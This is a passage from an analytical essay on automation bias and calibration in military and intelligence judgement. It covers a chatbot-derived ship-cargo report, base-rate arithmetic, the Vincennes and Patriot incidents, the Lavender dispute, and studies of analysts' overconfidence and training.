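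Once the report had circulated, its readers could have asked what it was based on. They were less able than the analyst to judge it, because they had the conclusion without the chatbot conversation that produced it. Officials learned of the chatbot only when they re-examined the intelligence, which suggests that the report did not make the chatbot's use obvious, whatever the rules on citing AI output required. The officers planning the interception could also have asked for confirmation before any aircraft took off.

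The check that worked came after all of these. Most accounts credit unnamed "officials", while The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts", who could be the same people. Their reason for looking matters more than their job titles. If the military always re-examines the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, a planned safeguard worked, although very late. If one person happened to have doubts, the outcome depended on luck, and a similar report might have got through.

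### Whether it was automation bias

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking it. If the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer without verifying it, they made a commission error, as the students in Skitka's study did when they followed false prompts. Not checking a tool can be reasonable when its mistakes are rare and easy to fix, but it would be hard to justify for a claim that could lead to a clash with China.

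But CNN's sources described what the analyst did without explaining why. If the analyst checked the manifest, did not know the goods and misread it in the same way as the chatbot, the error would not be automation bias. Several of CNN's sources said younger analysts are more inclined to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny. That general impression tells us little about this analyst, and the retellings of CNN's story leave out the analyst's age and experience.

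Automation bias is a less accurate label for most of the people who acted on the mistake. The officers who prepared the interception apparently did not know that they were relying on AI. They trusted an analyst's report, as they would have done before chatbots existed.

Pressure to publish quickly is one rival explanation. Intelligence officials told CNN that AI has increased the pressure on analysts to produce and share intelligence fast. A hurried analyst may skip a check she knows she should make, even if she doesn't especially trust the AI. If speed was the main cause, reports that hurried analysts wrote without AI should contain unchecked claims about as often as reports they wrote with it. Nobody has published that comparison. Time pressure and overconfidence in AI can also work together, because an analyst on a deadline has a reason to want the quick answer a chatbot supplies.

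Missing guidance is another possible explanation. US officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under different instructions, with no single set of standards for verifying what the tools produce. This helps explain why no rule stopped the report from going out. It explains less well why the analyst believed the answer, because analysts had to weigh the quality of their sources long before chatbots existed. The analyst's own command may also have had standards, even though there was no single set for the whole government.

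The report's format probably explains its spread better than either. Ynetnews describes the standard intelligence report as a type of document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. That habit is reasonable when the format indicates that a trained person has weighed the sources, but a chatbot can produce the same format in seconds, whether or not anyone has weighed them. If the analyst had sent colleagues the chatbot's raw answer and said where it came from, some might have questioned it. An experiment could test this by giving officers the same claim in both forms and varying whether they know that AI was involved.

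Confirmation bias may also have made American officers readier to believe the report, whatever its source. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* says the war with Iran had begun over Washington's vow to keep nuclear weapons from the country, so a report of nuclear components on a ship in the region matched what the officers already feared.

A different failure in the same war shows why these causes are worth separating. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times account of an investigation into a missile strike on an Iranian school, which killed an estimated 120 children. The military used AI to select targets in that campaign, but the two main failures investigators found were a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that did not exchange information. Telling analysts to be more sceptical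 of AI would not have fixed either failure.

The record of the analyst's conversation with the chatbot would resolve much of the uncertainty about the ship report, because it would show what the analyst asked, whether the chatbot cited its sources and whether the analyst questioned the answer. Based on what CNN's sources have described, automation bias is a reasonable guess about the analyst's error, but the report's familiar format better explains why its readers trusted it.

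### Why most alarms about rare cargo are false

As with the rare missile launchers, even a very good tool would produce mostly false alarms about a cargo this rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that one ship in 10,000 carries components for a nuclear weapons programme, and that a tool detects 95 per cent of these ships and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others. Among a million ships, 100 carry such components, and the tool flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the other 999,900. Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are true, or about one in 106.

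The alarm has a 0.9 per cent chance of being true, although an officer who hears that the tool catches 95 per cent of such cargoes may think the chance is 95 per cent. The alarm is still useful, because it makes this ship about 94 times more likely than an average ship to be carrying components. That is a good reason to spend an hour checking the manifest, but not to send an armed boarding party.

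The answer depends heavily on which ships the tool examines. The table keeps the same tool and changes only how common the cargo is.

| Ships carrying such cargo | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |

If earlier intelligence had already singled out the Chinese ship, the analyst would be right to start from one of the lower rows, but could not then count that intelligence again. If an intercepted message had raised suspicion about the ship, and the chatbot relied on the same message to identify the cargo, the chatbot's answer added much less than the table implies.

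The example also assumes that someone has measured the tool's error rates. A chatbot's rate of false alarms can change with the wording of the question. Asking what a list of industrial parts is for may produce an unremarkable answer, while asking whether any of them could be used in a nuclear weapon makes a yes more likely. If such wording raised the false-alarm rate from 1 to 5 per cent, only about one in 527 alarms in the original example would be true.

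### When several agencies use the same model

Using a second tool is a good way to check a doubtful alarm if its mistakes are unrelated to the first tool's. With the same error rates and one ship in 10,000 carrying such cargo, a second independent alarm raises the chance that the cargo is real from 0.9 to 47 per cent, and a third raises it to 99 per cent.

If the second agency puts the same manifest into the same model, it will probably get the same answer for the same reason. Two agencies will then seem to agree, but the chance that the alarm is correct will stay close to 0.9 per cent. Even if the second tool repeats only half of the first one's false alarms and still detects 95 per cent of the real cargoes, the chance after two alarms is only 1.8 per cent.

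Agencies could easily overestimate how independent their tools are. CNN's sources described a patchwork of different systems, but a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If that is right, two agencies may have products with different names that are built on the same model and make the same mistakes. Even different models could be misled by the same faulty report, such as a manifest with a mistranslated entry.

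Repetition can also build up as agencies reuse one another's reports. Intelligence officers have long called it circular reporting when one source reaches a reader by several routes and looks like several sources. Suppose that one agency publishes a chatbot's guess about a ship's cargo as a report. An analyst at a second agency includes it in a summary, and a third agency's AI tool finds both documents and describes the claim as supported by multiple reports. The guess looks better supported at each step, although nobody has inspected the cargo. In the ship episode, however, a single report was enough to get aircraft into the air, according to CNN's sources.

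In Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, responded to the story by urging analysts to keep checking information against multiple sources. That advice works only if the sources are independent, and a chatbot can make it hard to tell whether they are. Open-source records and intercepted signals are useful together partly because one can contradict the other. An analyst who reads them separately can notice that the intercepts suggest weapons parts while the manifest lists farm machinery. A chatbot that merges them into a single answer may hide the disagreement, and a second analyst who starts from that answer has nothing independent to compare it with.

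## Air defence and target lists: the Vincennes, the Patriot and Gaza

Air defence crews do work similar to an intelligence analyst's. They identify objects from incomplete sensor readings, usually in minutes or less. Official inquiries have examined their worst mistakes far more closely than anyone has examined the ship report. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser, had correct data but acted on a false belief. In 2003 US Army Patriot missile crews accepted false classifications from their computers. Much less is public about Lavender, a system linked to Israel's lists of human targets in Gaza. In all three cases it matters whether the operators made a mistake or followed orders that made the error likely.

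### What the Vincennes recorded

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system linked a long-range radar to computers that tracked aircraft and steered missiles. Investigators reconstructed the flight's last seven minutes from the system's tapes, as Fogarty reported in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988).

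An important reading came from identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which queries an aircraft's transponder by radio and receives a code in reply. Airliners answer in Mode III, which military aircraft can also use, but only military aircraft answer in Mode II. The table compares the tapes with what crew members reported or later recalled.

| | Aegis tapes | Crew members |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III only, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
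| Altitude at 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| Altitude at missile launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed in the last minute | About 380 knots | 445 knots |

Some of these memories may have formed afterwards. Fogarty concluded that one supervisor's figure of 7,800 feet was the airliner's true height 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. But the captain did hear reports that the aircraft was descending in the 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire.

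Both *AI Safety and Automation Bias* and *What is Human in Judgment?* state that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. But Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of Fogarty's report that Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type and that people still had to judge this themselves. The crew therefore had no correct label to reject, though they did have the correct altitude, speed and code, and could have worked out from these that the aircraft was probably an airliner.

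### How the crew came to see a fighter

The F-14 label began when the sailor in charge of identification matched a real signal to the wrong aircraft. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but his IFF equipment did not follow moving aircraft automatically, so it stayed set to that distance for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Fogarty thought the signal, a Mode II reply, could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield, because the weather that day carried signals unusually far. The sailor had also checked the timetable of civil flights, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late.

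The crew had strong reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend, and an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. The Vincennes was also fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its two guns had jammed, and when the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, books and loose equipment fell to the floor of the room where the crew were tracking the aircraft. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats.

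The sailor who called out the falling altitude had a read-out that would have shown it rising. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts incoming data to fit what he already expects. Fogarty also allowed that the sailor may simply have confused altitude with range, which was falling, or read out ranges that others took for altitudes. Either mistake would explain the altitude reports, but not why other people also remembered a descent. They may have got the idea from hearing him, and Crowe could not tell whether they had reached the conclusion independently.

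Nobody stopped the error as it moved up the chain. The officer advising the captain on air threats could have checked the altitude on a read-out in front of him. He testified that data "doesn't mean anything" to him because he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. The officer who should have provided a second check had not finished qualifying for his post. The captain's large screens could not display altitude, so he relied on what people told him. Meanwhile, other crew members were radioing the aircraft warnings that gave its correct altitude. One officer stood up and said the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

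The captain of the USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft harmless. He noted that it would not pass close to his ship, that it was emitting no fighter radar, and that even if it was an F-14, it had little ability to attack ships. The comparison supports the view that stress and expectation mattered on the Vincennes, but it is imperfect because the aircraft was flying towards the Vincennes and the Sides was not in the gunfight.

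The false belief also persisted after the engagement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving outside its air corridor, but the investigation found that it had been climbing within the corridor.

The three senior officers who reviewed the evidence disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty wrote that if the captain had relied only on the Aegis data, he might not have fired. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have counted as "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. An attacker could have used a civil code or an air corridor as cover, and the aircraft was not answering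 warnings.

Whoever is right, the Vincennes is a poor example of algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because nothing suggests that the crew thought people identified aircraft better than computers did. They expected an attack, seized on one electronic reading that fitted this expectation, and then trusted colleagues more than the figures on their consoles. An analyst who decides early what a photograph shows, and takes a confident colleague's word for the details, could make the same mistake without having any view about machines.

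### Patriot crews and the false missile

Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003 failed in the opposite way. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes three incidents that March and April. In two, Patriots shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three aircrew. In the other, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked a US fighter, and the pilot bombed the radar. The system also appears to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so the crews had good reason to value it.

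The British case has the clearest public record. A Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and got no reply, so they fired, as their rules of self-defence allowed. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, although FlightGlobal (2004) reports that it had seemed to the aircrew to be working.

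According to FlightGlobal, the newly trained operators were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had less than a minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, gives three minutes between the classification and the Tornado's destruction. Even three minutes would have helped only if someone could supply new information, because the symbol, the lack of an IFF response and the rules all supported firing.

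Someone who knew the system's weaknesses might still have hesitated, since the Tornado was flying as one of a pair. The Cove reports that the criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they had to cover missiles from around the world. Such broad criteria miss few real missiles but cause more false alarms, and the people who set them had made that choice before this crew used the system.

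The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry reached a similar view. In the minister's summary, recorded in Hansard (2004), the battery misidentified the Tornado "in following its self-defence rules of engagement". Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists the contributing factors. They include the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the doctrine for firing and the crew's training, along with the control of airspace and the fact that the battery was operating autonomously. ("Autonomously" here describes the battery's links to other units. It did have a crew.)

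In the United States the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary, reviewed all three incidents. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that the Army had given Patriot too much autonomy and that soldiers should have had a larger part in choosing targets. The panel also blamed poor combat identification and the failure to combine Patriot's radar picture with data from other sensors. More human control would have helped little unless these problems were also fixed, because the crew that fired on the Tornado needed a second source of information as well as the authority to stop. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel as calling the weakness "not exactly a surprise" and wondering why nobody had fixed it.

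### How the Army and the Navy use similar machines

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues compare the US Navy and Army because the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot work in similar ways. Both systems can leave identification to a person or do it automatically. They can also pick out threats for a person to engage, or fire without a human command. The services differ in how they tell crews to use the systems.

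| | Army: Patriot | Navy: Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Use of automation | 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default | Several sailors work on identifying a track and can do so manually even in an autonomous mode |
| Training | Critics said it stressed rote drills over judgement | A 1991 manual warned that IFF might malfunction and placed heavy responsibility on the crew |
| Overruling the system | A person can halt an automatic engagement | A person can halt an automatic engagement |

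The bottom row matters less than it seems to. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode, and a soldier confirmed the engagement. These soldiers had more control than the power to stop an automatic launch, because Patriot could not fire without their approval. Kahn and colleagues attribute the confirmations to doctrine, training and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War, which together taught operators to react fast and trust the system.

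Certification is harder to compare. Kahn and colleagues list it among the choices through which an organisation can build in a bias, but they do not describe how the two services certify crews. Certification can fail, as it did on the Vincennes, where the captain had certified all his officers for their watches, including the one who had not completed the standard qualification.

The comparison shows that neither approach prevents disaster, but it can't show which is safer, because it rests on a few accidents and not on a count of how often each service's crews identified targets correctly. The tasks also differ. A crew facing a ballistic missile may have no time to identify it manually, which gives the Army a reason for its default other than excessive faith in computers. The manual cited for the Navy's attitude dates from three years after the Vincennes fired, so it may partly reflect lessons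 from the incident.

The same manual also advised crews who were short of time and could get no correct IFF reply to assume that the contact was an enemy. This advice complicates the view that the Navy trusts people. A crew can distrust its equipment and still follow a rule that makes missing information a reason to fire. The Patriot crew treated the Tornado's lack of an IFF reply in much the same way.

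### Disputed accounts of Lavender

The dispute over Gaza is largely about whether such a rule existed. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The sources said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found about 90 per cent correct, and then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

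The Israeli military denied this, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether a person was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues write that early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they say the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

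Each account has a weakness. Abraham's sources had first-hand knowledge but were anonymous, and the 20 seconds that one officer reported spending on each target may not have been typical. The military had an obvious interest in denying the story, and a directive to examine every target does not prove that anyone followed it. The footnote relies on one article and says only that the first reports were "likely incorrect".

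The later reading conflicts less with the first reports than it seems to. Commanders who accepted a 10 per cent error rate could have left officers little reason or time to look further. The later reading also does not vindicate the denial, because if commanders chose how much confidence to require from Lavender, the system was doing more than storing records.

A commander's choice of cut-off score can greatly change how many innocent people are on a target list before any officer sees a name. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, a system scores people by how likely they are to be militants. A strict cut-off produces a list of 1,000 names, 50 of them wrong, while a looser one produces 2,000, with 300 wrong. The looser cut-off puts six times as many innocent people on the list, even with the same software and officers.

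Staffing can limit the review just as much. One officer can get through 1,000 names in under six hours at 20 seconds a name, but would need 167 hours at ten minutes a name. A commander who assigns one officer to finish the list by tomorrow has in effect decided how carefully that officer will read. Checking only that the target is male would also leave every wrongly listed man on the list.

Written orders and logs could settle much of the dispute. The orders would show what commanders required, and the logs would show how long officers spent on each name and how many names they rejected. If 10 per cent of the names on a list were wrong and officers rejected almost none, the review caught few of the errors, however long it took.

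### Biased people and bad rules

An operator with no automation bias can act just as a biased one would if her organisation's rules order her to accept the system's output. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues briefly make this distinction. They treat misuse of these systems as human error unless procedures tell operators to carry out recommendations without thinking critically.

One way to distinguish individual error from a problem with the rules is to imagine a calm, well-trained replacement under the same orders. On the Vincennes, the replacement might have glanced at the altitude and told the captain that the aircraft was climbing. At the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado, the replacement would have seen the same missile symbol and no IFF response, with the same permission to fire, and would probably have fired. This suggests individual error on the Vincennes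 and a problem with the rules at the Patriot battery.

Neither verdict is complete. If Crowe was right that any unidentified aircraft on that course counted as hostile, a correct altitude report might not have saved Flight 655, and the rule deserves more of the blame. In the Patriot case, the inquiry cited training as well as the rules. Operators who work under a default for years can also come to accept the machine's classification out of habit, even when they have time to question it.

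The remedy for individual error is to make checking easier and to practise it under pressure. After the Vincennes shootdown, Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the IFF equipment follow the selected aircraft. He also proposed missile exercises with some drones flying like airliners, so that crews could practise holding fire. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the defence secretary also promised psychological testing for Aegis operators. Testing may screen out people who cope badly with stress, but it would not have made the aircraft's altitude easier for the captain to see.

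A bad rule has to be fixed differently, by the people with authority to change it. For Patriot that meant narrower criteria for recognising a missile, a different default mode and better links to other units. Telling the crew to be more sceptical would have left them with no good option, because their orders allowed them to fire and hesitating could have killed them if the missile had been real. A rule can be right despite its errors if a miss would do more harm than a false alarm, but whoever sets it should know roughly how many mistakes it will cause and take responsibility for them.

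The same distinction applies to an intelligence agency whose managers tell analysts to read only the reports that a triage tool scores above 80. An analyst who misses a decisive cable scored at 75 has followed instructions, and training her to trust the tool less will not change which reports she is told to read. Her managers would have to lower the threshold or have someone read a sample of the reports below it.

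For Lavender, the remedy depends on which account is true. If the directives required an independent examination and officers skipped it, the military needed supervisors who checked the reviews and gave officers time to do them. If commanders approved lists they knew were about 10 per cent wrong, no instruction to the reviewing officers would have been enough, and the commanders would have had to justify that error rate, legally and morally, or change it.

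## How accurately security professionals judge their own certainty, and training that improves it

Officers on the Vincennes trusted colleagues who sounded sure and were wrong. An analyst who works with AI has to decide how far to trust the machine's confidence and her own. Studies of how well security professionals judge their own certainty seem to conflict. Officials who answered surveys were far too sure of themselves, while the forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports were slightly too cautious. In 2020 the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) also compared analysts directly with a machine in a small test.

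### One ship and four analysts

DIA had four analysts and a machine assess whether a particular ship was in US waters. Terry Busch, technical director of a DIA programme for machine-assisted analysis, described the test at an online event reported in Nextgov's *Artificial Intelligence Outperforms Human Analysts In This Key Area*. The analysts used four different methods and the machine used two, and all concluded that the ship was there. The experimenters then removed the feed from the Automatic Identification System, which tracks ships worldwide, leaving only weaker evidence such as social media posts that mentioned the ship.

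Both the people and the machine should then have become less confident. According to Busch, the machine's confidence ratings fell more than the people's did, but they still indicated that it was probably right.

One ship is too few to show whose confidence was better calibrated, meaning closer to the share of their answers that proved right. If the ship was in US waters, the analysts who stayed confident gave the better answer. They may have remembered it from the first round, since Nextgov doesn't say whether they started afresh. Busch gave no confidence figures, and Nextgov called the results preliminary. He credited the caution to "the machine, and those responsible for doing the machine learning", so the caution may partly reflect the developers' choices.

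Busch warned that machines can also err in the other direction, and said DIA had seen one "retrain itself to error". This can happen when a system learns from its own earlier output and treats a past mistake as evidence, which increases its confidence in that mistake.

### What nearly 2,000 officials thought they knew

The evidence about people is much better. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by 1,894 national security officials attending four military colleges in North America and Europe between 2015 and 2023. The officials came from over forty NATO allies and partners. About three-quarters were serving military officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies.

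Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

| Chance the officials gave | Share of statements that were true |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 80% | 55% |
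| 90% | 57% |
| 95% | 62% |

Officials were wrong more than a quarter of the time even when they gave a statement a zero or 100 per cent chance of being true. Some answered using the terms in US intelligence reports, and the statements they called "almost certain" were true 68 per cent of the time. All nineteen groups were overconfident, and soldiers and civilians did not differ significantly.

Friedman scored each person with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one), so lower scores are better. Someone who gives 90 per cent to a statement scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false. Answering 50 per cent to everything earns 0.250. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68 per cent of them did worse than 0.250.

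The statements the officials thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. A person who says 90 per cent and is right 57 per cent of the time has an expected score of 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 = 0.354. Saying 60 per cent about the same statements would improve it to 0.246. Friedman calculated that 96 per cent of the officials would have scored better by being less certain about every judgement.

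Such overconfidence could lead an analyst to reject good advice even if she has no dislike of machines. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure of a yes-or-no answer and disagrees with a tool that is right 85 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, she can calculate a 61 per cent chance that she is right, so she keeps her answer. But if her "90 per cent" answers are right only 57 per cent of the time, the same calculation with the correct figure gives her a 19 per cent chance.

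The officials were also too ready to believe the statements they were shown. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The two average answers should add up to about 100 per cent. Across 280 questions, the average total was 110 per cent, and the total exceeded 100 per cent on 244 questions. An officer who asks whether a ship is carrying nuclear components may therefore get a higher estimate of that possibility than one who asks what the ship is carrying. Friedman recommends considering several possibilities at once.

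The officials were even more overconfident about forecasts than about factual questions. This helps answer the objection that quiz writers like surprising facts, which make anyone look overconfident, because nobody could choose the forecasts for their surprising outcomes. However, there were only about 2,500 forecasts, and they may have been harder than the factual questions.

A more serious limitation is that the officials answered quickly, alone and often about subjects outside their expertise. Friedman accepts that the survey measured their intuitions rather than the judgements they make at work. He argues that intuitions still matter because first impressions influence later analysis and some decisions leave no time for analysis.

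### Canadian forecasts that were too cautious

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts from real intelligence reports. Fifteen analysts had written them between March 2005 and December 2011 for the Middle East and Africa division of the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. In internal drafts, the division gave each forecast a probability from 0 to 10 out of 10. One draft, for example, called it very unlikely (1 out of 10) that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Outside experts later determined what had happened.

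In 94 per cent of cases, the analysts gave a probability above 50 per cent to an event that happened or below 50 per cent to one that did not. Their average Brier score, on which lower is better, was 0.074. A forecaster who always gave the overall rate at which the predicted events occurred would have scored 0.240. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, by an average of 7.6 percentage points.

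Because this error was consistent, Mandel and Barnes could largely correct it with a formula that pushes every probability further from 50 per cent. If *f* is the original forecast, the corrected forecast is *f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ), and *a* = 2.2 fit best. This turns 75 per cent into about 92 and 90 per cent into about 99. After the corrected forecasts were rounded to the division's own scale, the typical gap between stated probability and outcome fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes tested the formula on the same forecasts they fitted it to, and they advise other agencies to study their own records before copying it.

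Underconfidence can also lead an analyst to defer to a machine when she shouldn't. Suppose she is 75 per cent confident in judgements that are right 90 per cent of the time, and again disagrees with a tool that is right 85 per cent of the time. She will estimate her chance of being right at 35 per cent and accept the tool's answer, when her real chance is 61 per cent. She has underestimated herself rather than overestimated the machine, though an observer might call this automation bias.

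The good results cover only the 39 per cent of the division's 3,881 judgements that Mandel and Barnes scored. They left out conditional forecasts ("if X happens, then Y is likely"), explanations of past or current events, forecasts that used words such as "could" or "might", and forecasts too vague to check. Adding the "could" and "might" forecasts back as fifty-fifty judgements raised the Brier score only to 0.097, so leaving them out does not explain the good results. But the study provides little evidence about judgements of present fact, such as what a ship is carrying.

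*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) found the same pattern in a larger set of 2,013 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely". Other agencies have done less well. Friedman cites a study by Miller of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in National Intelligence Estimates, the US agencies' most formal joint assessments. The judgements were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Stastny and Lehner studied 99 forecasts by US analysts and found overconfidence on some subjects, underconfidence on others and poor calibration overall.

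### Why the studies disagree

The kinds of questions they answered probably explain much of the difference between Friedman's officials and the Canadian analysts. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Friedman chose the questions for his officials, whereas the Canadian analysts wrote forecasts on subjects they knew. Many of the events the analysts considered, such as a new war within six months, are also rare.

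Mandel and Barnes doubt that easy questions explain the underconfidence, because it was greater on forecasts that experts rated as harder. But the analysts did well even on these. Among the harder forecasts, there was a 91 per cent chance that analysts had given a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not. So forecasts that were hard by the division's standards may still have been easy compared with Friedman's questions.

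Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, offer more direct evidence that the type of question matters. They asked 70 Canadian intelligence analysts two kinds of question about the populations of large cities. The analysts were underconfident when judging true-or-false statements comparing two cities. But the same analysts were overconfident when asked for a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained a city's population, because their ranges were much too narrow.

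Review before publication is another likely cause. A manager reviewed the Canadian forecasts, and the analysts normally consulted other experts while drafting. They therefore had to defend extreme claims, whereas nobody challenged Friedman's officials. But National Intelligence Estimates also go through extensive review, and Miller found their early judgements overconfident. An agency could measure how much review helps by saving each analyst's first private estimate and comparing its accuracy with the published estimate's.

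Analysts may also be cautious because they have to answer for their mistakes. Mandel and Barnes suggest this as one reason the Canadian analysts were more underconfident on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Kelly and Mandel expected analysts to be overconfident in an anonymous test, where nobody would blame them for an error, but the analysts were still underconfident on the true-or-false statements. Fear of blame therefore cannot be the whole explanation, unless analysts carry caution learned at work into other settings.

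Feedback explains less of the difference. Weather forecasters and experienced bridge players, who soon learn whether they were right, are very well calibrated. But neither Friedman's officials nor the Canadian analysts had routinely received scores for their judgements. The analysts did get comments from managers and colleagues, which may have taught them to be careful without showing them that they had become too careful.

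### Brief training for officials and volunteers

Friedman also tested whether a warning would help. At the start of the survey, he gave 689 randomly chosen officials a short text, while 643 others went straight to the questions. The text said that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain, and it included a graph of the error. Officials spent an average of two minutes on the text.

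Officials who read the text had an average Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for those who did not. The improvement was a quarter of a standard deviation in individual scores, but the readers still did worse than someone would by answering 50 per cent every time. Greater caution accounted for 91 per cent of the gain, so the text did little to help officials tell which of their judgements deserved confidence. Everyone took the survey only once, so Friedman could not test whether the effect lasted.

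The Good Judgment Project ran a much longer test, in which volunteers forecast world events in tournaments between 2011 and 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored the tournaments. Each year the volunteers chose among 100 to 150 questions that the agencies considered relevant, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course lasting less than an hour, described in *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016).

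| Year | Improvement in Brier score over untrained volunteers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% (probability course), 11% (scenario course) |
| 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 4 | 7% |

The trained volunteers were more accurate at both the start and the end of each season, which lasted about nine months. This is much better evidence of a lasting effect than a single survey. But the analysis left out people who had forecast on 30 or fewer questions. If the course led weaker forecasters to drop out, part of the apparent benefit came from their absence.

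Unlike Friedman's text, the course taught volunteers how to reach an estimate. They learned to average independent evidence, update a forecast as news arrived, look for statistical models and start from a comparison class, a group of similar cases whose outcomes are known. Chang and colleagues illustrate this last method with Iraq before the 2003 invasion. About 13 per cent of the world's countries had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, as did about 17 per cent of countries in the Middle East. US analysts judged it highly probable that Iraq had programmes for such weapons. Evidence about Iraq could have justified a much higher figure than 17 per cent, but an analyst who started from that figure would have had to explain why her estimate was so much higher.

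In the fourth year, trained volunteers marked which of the course's principles they had used to explain their forecasts. Those who cited comparison classes made more accurate forecasts. But volunteers chose when to use comparison classes, so the result may partly reflect the kinds of questions the method suits. Using the course's lessons on politics, such as studying the main leaders and their preferences, was not linked to greater accuracy.

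The content of the course may not have produced all of the benefit. In the first year, some volunteers took a different course on imagining scenarios and questioning assumptions, similar to training that intelligence analysts already receive. They improved about as much as those who had studied probability. Trained volunteers also revised their forecasts more often that year, averaging 1.58 forecasts per question against 1.35, so some of the gain came from extra work that the training encouraged.

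### When training makes good judges worse

Kelly and Mandel's trial was the only one in which all the participants were working intelligence analysts. One of the organisations that employed them had already used a commercial calibration course and wanted to know whether it worked. The 70 analysts answered questions before and after taking the course, which lasts three to four hours. The trial had no untrained group for comparison.

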